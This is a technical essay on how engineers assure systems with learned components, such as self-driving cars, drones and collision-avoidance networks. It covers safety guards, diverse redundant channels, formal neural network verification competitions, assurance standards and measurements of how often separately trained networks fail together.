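| Backup guard only | Its own conventional sensing | Assured |
| Action guard only | The main system's learned perception | Unassurable |
| Action guard and backup guard | Learned perception for one, conventional sensing for the other | Assured, because of the backup |
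| Action guard with a different perception system of its own | A separate learned model | Unassurable |
| Action guard, with different perception systems building one shared model | A combined learned model | Weakly assured |
| The same, with a backup guard | The combined model and conventional sensing | Assured, because of the backup |
| The same, with several backup guards for different conditions | The combined model and conventional sensing | Assured, because of the backups |

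"Unassurable" means that engineers can verify the guard's rules but cannot justify a limit on how often its picture of the world is wrong. "Weakly assured" means that an argument from diversity supports some confidence in that picture. On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, weak assurance means about one failure in a thousand, whereas fatal accidents in aircraft and cars must be limited to about one in a billion hours. Every arrangement they call assured includes a backup guard that does not need learned perception. The other parts affect how well the system works and how often the backup has to act.

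An action guard with its own perception system would sometimes find a pedestrian whom the main system missed. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such a guard could help, but they object that neither system's model has any assurance unless something compares the two. They give more credit to a combined model, but combining models can introduce new errors, as it did in a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. The difference between "unassurable" and "weakly assured" therefore depends largely on how much credit diversity deserves, which is disputed.

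The word "assured" in the table fits the drone well, but for a car, Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers must still justify which hazards the backup covers and establish whether people will accept its interventions.

### A guard that may be perfect

Two channels rarely fail independently, so engineers cannot simply multiply their failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that a different multiplication is valid when one channel is simple enough that it may contain no faults.

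Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The secondary system is much simpler and uses hard-wired circuits. Assessors might reasonably believe that its design has no faults, though they could not be certain.

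Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *p*A be the probability that A fails on a random demand. Let *p*B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*A × *p*B

The inequality allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does, so it does not assume that the channels fail independently. The multiplication is valid because B's imperfection is a fixed property of its design and does not depend on the demand. Learning that B has a fault somewhere therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand. With two ordinary channels, by contrast, a failure of A suggests that the demand is a hard one, which makes a failure of B more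 likely.

For example, if A fails once in a thousand demands and assessors are 99 per cent sure that B is perfect, the system's probability of failure on demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This figure combines a 99 per cent chance that the two channels never fail together with a 1 per cent chance that they fail together up to once in a thousand demands. A manufacturer with a large fleet faces that 1 per cent chance for every system at once, because they all share B's design.

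The result suits learned components because assessors do not need to understand A, only to estimate how often it fails. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can support estimates as low as about one in 10,000. But the tests must draw on the same mixture of demands as real use, and testers must be able to tell whether A handled each demand correctly.

The conditions on B are stricter. It must be simple, and engineers must support the claim that it is perfect with extensive analysis, preferably including formal proof. If B fails even once in the assessment tests, the claim is false and the developers have to replace B entirely. A guard that relies on a learned pedestrian detector cannot qualify, because the detector will certainly miss someone eventually. Its *p*B is therefore 1, and the bound is no better than A's own failure rate.

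Assessors also have to allow for causes that affect both channels, such as a shared sensor or a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for these:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B

With *C* at one in 100,000, the example above gives a total of about two in 100,000. Improving both channels until *p*A and *p*B are each one in 10,000 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above one in 100,000. Once the product is much smaller than *C*, better channels hardly help, and lowering the total much further requires a stronger case against shared causes.

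*C* also covers dependence between assessors' beliefs about *p*A and *p*B. Nobody knows either figure exactly, and assessors who see A fail in testing may doubt whether the developers understood the requirements for B. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) presents another treatment, which does not assume that these beliefs are independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one of its results as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95 per cent confident that *p*A is below one in 10,000 and 90 per cent confident of the same for *p*B, they can be 85 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the model to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

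### Faults that come with the guard

A guard is also another part that can fail. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to a monitor that watches a continuously running system, like the one on the drone. Suppose the learned controller would cross the fence once in 1,000 flight hours, and the guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that could make it miss the crossing. Multiplying the two gives one crossing in a million flight hours. If the controller and guard share a satellite receiver that gives a dangerously wrong position once in a million hours, the total rate doubles.

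The guard also adds the risk of intervening when nothing is wrong. If a false alarm makes the drone pause, a modest standard may be enough. If the response is dangerous, assessors may need to put the probability that the guard has any fault that could cause a false alarm as low as one in a million. Failure-free testing can relax this requirement by showing that even a faulty guard would rarely raise a false alarm.

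Two incidents show how difficult the balance is. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but another computer ignored its warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added that condition to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

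On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor intended to catch faulty data triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover from a stall. Its designers had considered a roll rate above 40 degrees per second physically implausible, so they treated it as a sign of a faulty data connection. The stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast.

As with the Boeing 737 MAX, the mistake was in the requirements, which the software met. This limits what a small *p*B can establish, because even a perfect guard can fail to protect the system if it checks the wrong condition.

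Littlewood and Rushby reply that engineers should take that condition from the safety case for the whole system, where they can weigh it against the consequences of a false alarm. For the A340, they would monitor how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier with little risk of false alarms. A mistaken warning would only have led the pilots to run through their standard checks. Littlewood and Rushby do not recommend a guard for every system. On Flight 903, no available measurement reliably indicated a faulty connection, so they suggest a different design, such as a fault-tolerant connection.

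### Crude interventions and layered protection

The simpler a guard is, the less it can distinguish, so it has to intervene in many situations that a better-informed system would handle smoothly. In a car, the closest equivalent to a conventional backup guard is automatic emergency braking, which combines a simple sensor such as radar with control rules based on vehicle dynamics. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers could assure it for narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it may brake when there is no hazard, or brake hard when slowing slightly a few seconds earlier would have been enough.

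Emergency braking also covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which existing braking systems did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. Even when the guard does not intervene, it restricts the main system, which has to avoid safe manoeuvres that might trigger the brakes. One possible reply is that the variety of causes matters less at the last second, when a car can only brake or swerve. A small set of guards might then be enough, but engineers would have to show that the set always chose the right response.

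Bloomfield and Rushby take their proposed remedy from nuclear power. A typical plant has a control system that runs it efficiently and safely. If conditions drift, a limitation system intervenes to keep the plant within safe limits while it continues to operate. A separate shutdown system stops the reactor if the plant still exceeds those limits. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety. The limitation system mainly keeps shutdowns rare, because they are disruptive and expensive.

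In a car, a learned main system would do the driving, and a conventional emergency system would be the last resort. A second learned system, placed between them, would handle only safety. Its local model could be simpler, recording obstacles without classifying them. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. As the car gets closer, the emergency system would detect an unknown obstacle and brake hard. The safety system would have detected it earlier and could have changed lanes.

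This arrangement makes better use of diversity than a vote does. Suppose the emergency system would brake hard once in 100 hours of driving without the middle layer. If the middle layer prevents nine in ten of these interventions, they occur once in 1,000 hours. If it shares more of the main system's weaknesses than the designers hoped and prevents only seven in ten, they occur about once in 330 hours. The ride is then less comfortable, but the safety argument is unaffected for every hazard the emergency system covers, because that argument does not rely on the middle layer.

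The middle layer can guard against missed pedestrians only if it has its own picture of the world, but differences between the two pictures can cause needless interventions. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend designing all the layers together. They also suggest monitoring less critical conditions that give early warning, which they call safety performance indicators. For example, if a car often comes within a metre of pedestrians, its sensors may be dirty, and if a whole fleet does so, the safety case may be wrong.

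The last arrangement in the table gives the car several emergency systems, each for a narrow set of conditions, so that they can be less crude than a single system. In dense traffic, a guard might use radar and brake hard. On a fast road, another could use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead and slow the car gently. A selector would have to recognise the conditions and choose the right guard. In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby think the selector could perhaps work without AI, whereas in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* they expect it to need machine learning but consider its task simple enough to assure. The selector has to be as dependable as the guards it selects, because if it mistakes a city street for a motorway, it may switch off the guard that the car needs.

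If the last layer of protection cannot sense a hazard, the other layers cannot make up for that. A reactor's shutdown system can measure temperature and pressure directly, and a reactor is safe once it has shut down. A car's emergency system cannot directly measure whether someone is about to step into the road, and stopping the car is not always safe, for example on a level crossing. Where no conventional sensor can detect the hazard in time, the only protection comes from the learned layers, which are at best weakly assured.

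## The view that the learned component itself can be verified

Because a guard cannot cover every hazard, some engineers try to justify confidence in the learned component itself, either by proving properties of the finished network or by controlling how developers train it.

Proof is possible in principle because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. As Pai notes, it gives the same answer to the same input, right or wrong, unless it keeps learning in use. If a proof rules out a particular mistake for every input in a given range, it no longer matters whether a second network would make the same mistake. Redundancy would then only have to protect against broken processors and corrupted memory, so three identical copies and a voter would be a sensible design again.

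### How a proof works

An engineer states a property by choosing a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet throughout it. For a pedestrian detector, the region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness step in each colour value, and the condition might be that the pedestrian's score stays above 0.5. Nobody could test all these images. Even a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 values, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of variants has 3,871 digits.

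A verification tool searches for an input in the region that violates the condition. If it can show that no such input exists, it has proved that the condition holds throughout the region. If it finds one, anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on that input. If it runs out of time, it returns no answer.

The simplest method calculates bounds on each layer's values from the bounds on the layer before. Take a toy network that decides whether to brake for a pedestrian in different lighting. Its input *x* runs from −1 (very dark) to 1 (very bright). It has one hidden layer with two neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the car brakes if the output *y* is above 0:

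*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, 1 − *x*)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 0.25

Many networks use a step called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The property to prove is that the car brakes in any lighting. Over the whole range, 2*x* lies between −2 and 2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2. Both 1 − *x* and *h*₂ also lie between 0 and 2. The output therefore lies between −0.25 and 3.75. Since the lower bound is negative, this does not prove the property, so the tool splits the range and repeats the calculation on each part.

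| Range of *x* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −0.25 to 3.75 | No answer, split |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 1 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 | Proof |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.25 to 2.75 | No answer, split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 1.75 | Proof |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.75 to 2.25 | Proof |

The first attempt failed because it combined the lowest value of *h*₁, which occurs when *x* is 0 or less, with the lowest value of *h*₂, which occurs only when *x* is 1. Smaller ranges exclude such impossible combinations, and the three ranges with proofs together cover −1 to 1. If the engineer had asked for *y* to stay above 1, the tool could have returned the counterexample *x* = 0, where *y* is 0.75.

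Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. When *x* is between 0 and 1, both neurons pass on their values unchanged, so the output simplifies to *y* = 0.75 + *x*. This proves the property for that range in one step. The leading tools compute linear bounds of this kind and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known success concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified an early prototype consisting of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Earlier tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

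Each ReLU neuron is in one of two states, either passing its value on or replacing it with zero. Once all the states are fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

Their method extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It starts from trial values that may violate some constraints, including the ReLU rule, and corrects the violations one by one. It splits on a neuron's state only occasionally, when corrections are not enough. In their experiments, many neurons never mattered to the search, which made the search at least ten times smaller.

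Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Engineers could write down these safety rules because the network has only five inputs, which describe properties of the two aircraft such as speed and course.

The same networks remain a standard test. Four properties are checked on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which gives 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each counterexample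 is an exact situation in which a prototype network breaks the stated property, so developers can examine it and decide how much it matters.

### What current tools can handle

The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the 2025 competition, one of which withdrew, and that there were 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won in both years, and in 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results varied widely between types of network and property.

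| Network | Size (parameters) | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about the positions and movements of two aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | Same label when one or more pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | Same label when pixels change slightly | 139 | 38 | 23 |
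| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label when pixels change by up to 1 to 15 units | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of VGG-16 but left more than a third of the transformer problems unresolved, although the transformers are about two thousand times smaller. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear calculation than ReLU networks, and each kind needs its own bounds. The rates are not directly comparable, because the designers of the transformer problems had removed the cases that a basic method could prove, while some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel.

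In 2025 the National Academies judged that methods for proving robustness did not scale to large, deep networks. The VGG-16 result weakens that judgment for small changes to an image, but it covers only 18 problems, and VGG-16 is a much older design than those used in current vision systems.

No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers. Two of the three networks classified more than 95 per cent of German test signs correctly, yet the winning tool found small changes to the images that altered the answer in 36 of 45 problems. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of stability. A designer who wanted to base a safety case on one of these networks would have learned from the attempt to verify it that it was unsuitable.

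The problem closest to pedestrian detection uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO. This detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and proposes five boxes for each of 169 grid cells. To verify it, a tool must prove that after any permitted change to the image, at least one box still identifies the original object with sufficient confidence. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. This shows that the method can handle boxes and scores as well as single labels, though the designers had to replace the main part of the detector with a much smaller network.

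When a tool returns no answer, the network may still be safe. One set of 120 problems includes networks that researchers rewrote into a form that is harder to verify but calculates exactly the same function. The third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved only 94 of the problems, but α,β-CROWN solved them all, so PyRAT's failures came from its method of proof.

### What provability costs

Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. One classified 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0 per cent would still be classified correctly if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. A network of the same type, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2 per cent correctly, and 35.5 per cent could be proved.

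This would be a bad trade-off for a pedestrian detector if the network became more stable on easy images by missing more people on hard ones. Computing time is another drawback, since 2,994 of 60,000 attempts on the six networks gave no answer even with 1,000 seconds for each problem.

The proofs also cover only the images that the engineers chose and small variations of them. On the road, a car's camera records different images, and the car cannot spend minutes verifying each one before deciding whether to brake. Proofs for 10,000 test images are useful evidence that the detector is generally stable, but extending that conclusion to other images requires a statistical argument.

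### Errors in the verifier

A verification tool is a program and may itself contain faults. When tools give conflicting results in the competition, the organisers check the counterexample from the tool that reports a violation by running the network on it. In the 2026 main track they counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner.

This check works only if some tool finds a counterexample. For the small vision transformer problems, the designers had already excluded images for which they could find one, so the check may not expose false proofs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these problems, compared with 123 for the winner, but it came tenth overall and gave ten incorrect results on other problems. Ladner and colleagues do not establish whether the 77 additional proofs are valid.

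Engineers can run several different verifiers and compare the results. This applies N-version programming to the proof and has the same weakness, because different verifiers can share mistakes. Ladner and colleagues identify a better long-term remedy, requiring each tool to write out its proof so that another program can check it. The checker could be much simpler than the tool.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and two computers may round differently. A counterexample very close to the boundary of a property may therefore appear on one machine but not on another. To make results reproducible, the organisers fixed the software version, the type of processor and a tolerance of 0.0001 for the outputs.

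A proof also does not cover a network whose stored weights have changed, for example through a bit flip, so even a perfectly verified network still needs duplicate hardware.

### The properties that engineers can state

The most serious limit is that the tools need a property stated in terms of the network's inputs, which would be true even if they were perfect and instantaneous. For ACAS Xu, "the other aircraft is more than a certain distance away" is stated in these terms because distance is an input. A camera-based detector takes pixel brightness values as inputs, so "there is a pedestrian within 50 metres" is not stated in terms of its inputs.

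Engineers therefore start from an image that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to it don't change the detector's answer. This rules out a real kind of failure, in which a trivial change to an image makes the detector miss a pedestrian. It doesn't help if the detector misses the man in the wheelchair in the original image. A tool might even prove that the detector still misses him under every permitted change.

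Robustness proofs often cover only extremely small changes to the input. In one set of problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The National Academies point out that these proofs cover narrow classes of change, so engineers still have to verify most of what matters by testing.

Engineers can verify more meaningful properties by putting a second network, which generates images, in front of the one being verified. Ladner and colleagues describe a generator that takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle ahead at that distance. The network being verified estimates the distance from the image. The combined network has only five inputs, and one of them is the true distance, so engineers can check whether the estimate is always close to it. On 21 such problems, the winner proved the property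 in 8 and found counterexamples in 12.

That property is much closer to what a driver cares about than stability under pixel changes. But it holds only for images the generator can produce. If a generator of pedestrians had learned from photographs with too few wheelchair users, the proof would leave them out for the same reason that the detector misses them. The engineer would have to justify the generator's coverage of the real world, which is the original problem in another network.

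Verifying networks that classify language leaves a similar gap. Two small networks in the competition classify sentences, one of which is meant to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. Engineers use a much larger language model to convert a sentence and many rewordings of it into points, each a list of 30 numbers. They then check whether the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all these points. The winner solved all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. However, a counterexample may be a point that no actual sentence produces, and a proof does not cover a rewording that falls outside the box.

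The competition's new format for stating properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows a property to refer to more than one network. Engineers could use this to prove that two redundant detectors never differ by more than the voter's tolerance within some input region, which would help avoid false alarms. This would not show that the detectors are right, because they would also agree if both wrongly returned an empty list.

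The case for verification is therefore strongest for learned controllers with a few measured inputs, where engineers can state a safety rule and cover the whole range of operation. Several sets of problems in the competition involve controllers of this type. In one, a tool has to prove that a learned controller keeps a drone stable within a certain range of states. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems in that set, proving stability in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. A verified controller like this could serve as the simple, possibly perfect channel in Littlewood and Rushby's argument, as long as the proof covers everything the channel has to do.

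### Assurance through data and process

When engineers cannot prove the property they want, they can try to show that they built the component carefully. Aviation already treats conventional software this way. As Pai explains, aviation guidelines limit the probability of failure for hardware but deliberately set no such limit for software. For software, they require a rigorous process for finding and correcting development errors, and the rigour increases with the harm a failure could cause.

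Pai expects regulators to require both a level of rigour and a numerical target for learned components, like the target for the "No Entry" sign detector. Under this scheme, redundancy can relax both requirements before anyone examines the network. Because the pilots also kept their own lookout, the sign detector was allowed a less rigorous process and a higher failure rate.

For a learned component, much of the process concerns data. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) has six stages, and developers build part of a safety case at each. They define the component's role in the system, derive its safety requirements, and then justify the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. The data must be relevant to the conditions of use, cover them completely, have accurate labels and include enough of each important kind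 of case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies this method to its pedestrian detector. AMLAS accounts for redundancy only indirectly, through the requirements that the system's designers assign to the component at the start.

The car industry's 2024 specification for AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, likewise calls for safety requirements, managed datasets and an argument that links the evidence to those requirements. It is used alongside ISO 26262, whose decomposition rule gives credit for independent channels. The European aviation regulator, EASA, calls its approach "learning assurance". Applicants must define the operational design domain, show that their data represent it, and verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft.

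Aviation's main industry standard for learned components has taken longer. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. SAE will publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. The committee issued a statement of concerns in 2021 and a taxonomy in 2024. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, with a deadline in mid-September, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which the committee presented to the US regulator that month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE also aims to complete a separate study by June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

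Process evidence is weaker for learned components than for conventional software, because a reviewer can trace the training data to a requirement but not the parameters that training produces. Developers may follow every step, document every image and still have a detector that misses wheelchair users at dusk. The process makes it more likely that someone notices wheelchairs are missing from the data, but developers need statistical testing to estimate a failure rate.

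### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of this view is a research programme called "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024. A world model would describe mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification would define which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is accurate.

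The drone inside its fence is a small example, with the formula for stopping distance as its world model and the fence as its specification. The programme aims to extend such guarantees to far more capable systems and more complicated surroundings. This would avoid the problem with pixels, because the specification would refer to people and vehicles in the world model rather than to the network's inputs.

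Critics reply that the proposal remains speculative. For a car in a city, the world model would have to include how people move and how they appear to the car's sensors in any weather. If engineers could write a model accurate enough to support a proof, they would already have solved most of the perception problem. If they train the model instead, they have another learned component to verify. For a system that gives advice, the specification would need a definition of harm that people could agree on.

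Supporters hope that AI systems will do much of the work of writing models and proofs. The competition offers some evidence that they can help write one part, the verifier. Developers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with an AI programming assistant, Claude Code, and it came second in 2026 with no incorrect results in the main track. But a verifier is the best-defined of the three parts, because the organisers could test it on thousands of problems that people had already stated precisely. There is no comparable test for whether a world model includes everyone who might cross the road.

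## Whether separately trained components fail independently

Every way of combining components gains from redundancy only as far as the components fail on different inputs. Engineers can measure the overlap with the correlation between failures, φ. It is 0 when two components fail independently and 1 when they fail on exactly the same inputs. If each has a probability of failure on demand *p*, then

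P(both fail) = *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in a hundred. If φ is 0, both miss the same person in one case in 10,000. If φ is 0.6, the formula gives 0.0001 + 0.00594, or about one case in 166. With φ at 0.6, when one detector misses someone, the other does too about 60 per cent of the time.

Better components do not solve the problem, because *p*² shrinks much faster than the correlation term. If each detector fails a tenth as often, a pair with φ = 0.6 fails together about a tenth as often, whereas an independent pair would fail together a hundredth as often.

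### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

Programs written by teams that had no contact with each other can still fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explained this with a model that treats each version as a random draw from all the programs that teams might have written for the same task. Each input *x* then has a difficulty θ(*x*), the chance that a randomly drawn version fails on it. For a detector, the difficulty of a photograph of a man in a wheelchair at dusk is the share of networks that would miss him, out of all those the same training method could produce.

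On any single input, two separately made versions do fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². The dependence appears when engineers average over all inputs:

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise, so in this model separately developed components fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent.

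Take a task where 1 per cent of inputs have a difficulty of 0.5 and the rest have a difficulty of 0.001.

| | Eckhardt and Lee's model | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| Two versions both fail | 0.25% | 0.0036% |
| A majority of three fails | 0.50% | 0.011% |

In this case φ is about 0.41. The vote removes nearly all the failures on easy inputs, but those were only a sixth of the total. On the difficult inputs each version has an even chance of failing, so voting makes no difference, even with five or fifty-one versions. If each version failed on those inputs with probability 0.6, one version would fail on 0.70 per cent of all inputs and a majority of seven on 0.71 per cent. In the journal version of their paper, Eckhardt and Lee give a condition for when several versions are better than one.

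Estimating θ for conventional software would take dozens of programming teams. Estimating it for a trained detector is much easier, because developers can train a hundred networks and count how many miss each person in a set of test images. The estimates cover only the people in those images, and they depend on the training data, since networks trained on other data might miss different people.

### Methods with different weaknesses

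Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop with different methods. An input may be hard for one method and easy for another, so each method has its own difficulty function. If version A comes from one method and version B from the other,

P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

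A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two components then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, and φ is negative.

Suppose low sun affects 1 per cent of inputs and has a difficulty (probability of failure) of 0.5 for a camera-based detector, while heavy spray affects a different 1 per cent and has the same difficulty for a lidar-based detector. On all other inputs, each detector has a difficulty of 0.001. Both detectors then fail together on 0.0011 per cent of inputs, less than a third of the rate expected if their failures were independent. If the same 1 per cent of inputs were difficult for both, for example those showing children half hidden behind parked vans, they would fail together on 0.25 per cent of inputs, the same rate as two camera-based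 detectors. Combining different methods therefore helps only to the extent that they have different weaknesses, and even very different methods can fail on the same inputs.

*Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) points out that both models give the expected behaviour of a randomly chosen pair of versions, whereas a user needs to know about one specific pair. A car manufacturer, for example, installs the same two or three networks in every car, and their failures may overlap more or less than average.

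The overlap can also change during development. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Something similar could happen with detectors if developers collect the images that any of three networks got wrong and retrain all three on them. Each network would improve, but the remaining mistakes may be the ones all three share.

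### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson carried out the best-known test of the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on one million random inputs.

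Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence with 99 per cent confidence. When they asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were very similar, as a model based on difficulty would suggest. Later studies traced shared failures to common readings of ambiguous passages in the specification and to similar design strategies.

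Supporters of N-version programming, including Avižienis, objected that the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment were students, that the program was small, and that the project lacked the strict rules an N-version project uses to isolate teams and remove ambiguities from the specification. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested a single assumption, and that one clear counterexample was enough to stop engineers from taking it for granted. They had concluded only that N-version programming could be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggested, not that it was useless.

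The reply is a convincing case against assuming independence, but the critics may still be right that a better process reduces the overlap in failures. Baudry and Monperrus cite studies in which conventional off-the-shelf database systems and web servers had very few failures in common. But the critics' remedy, a more careful specification, is not available for a pedestrian detector.

### Image classifiers

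Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) report the most direct measurements for learned components in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* They trained pairs of small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten letters and, separately, photographs of ten kinds of animals and machines. The two networks in a pair could share training data, architecture and the method for setting initial weights, or differ in any of these. They repeated every combination ten times.

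| Training data | Architecture and initial weights | φ for letters | φ for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Same | Different | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Different | Same | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Different | Different | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Changing the architecture and the weight initialization method made almost no difference to the correlation between the components' failures. Separate training data lowered the correlation noticeably, but statistical tests still rejected independence in every case.

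The networks with separate data were also less accurate, which cancelled the benefit. Average accuracy on letters fell from 91.2 to 89.6 per cent. With these accuracies and correlations, the formula for joint failure gives about 6.5 per cent for both the most similar pair and the most diverse pair. On the photographs, accuracy fell from 72.3 to 66.3 per cent and the estimated rate of joint failure rose from about 22 to 26 per cent, so a designer who looked only at φ would have chosen the worse pair.

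Machida's digit experiment points to a similar level of correlation between quite different learning algorithms. His published counts imply that the random forest and the support vector machine were both wrong on 170 of the 10,000 images. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be about 9. The correlation between their errors (φ) was about 0.56.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were. On the images that left the networks most uncertain, φ fell to roughly 0.25 for the most diverse pairs. On the images where they were most confident, φ was close to 1. The networks made few mistakes on these images but shared almost all of them. Some of these mistakes could be errors in the labels. If an annotator labelled a clear "g" as a "q", two networks that correctly read "g" both count as wrong. Any measurement of shared failures includes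 such cases, so label errors in the test set may account for part of a high correlation.

### Training networks to disagree

Because separately trained networks still shared so many errors, Gottschalk and colleagues tried to remove the overlap by training networks jointly. They added a penalty that applies when one network is wrong and another gives the same wrong answer a high probability. The developer chooses the strength of the penalty.

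With two networks and a moderate penalty, φ fell to about 0.5, and the accuracy of the pair's combined answer rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5 per cent. The strongest penalty brought φ below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average accuracy from over 91 per cent to about 72 per cent.

With five networks, the outcome depended on how the system used their answers.

| Training of five networks | Mean φ | At least one is right | At least three are right |
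|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, no penalty | 0.67 | 96% | 92% |
| Together, penalty of 10 | 0.53 | 97% | 90% |
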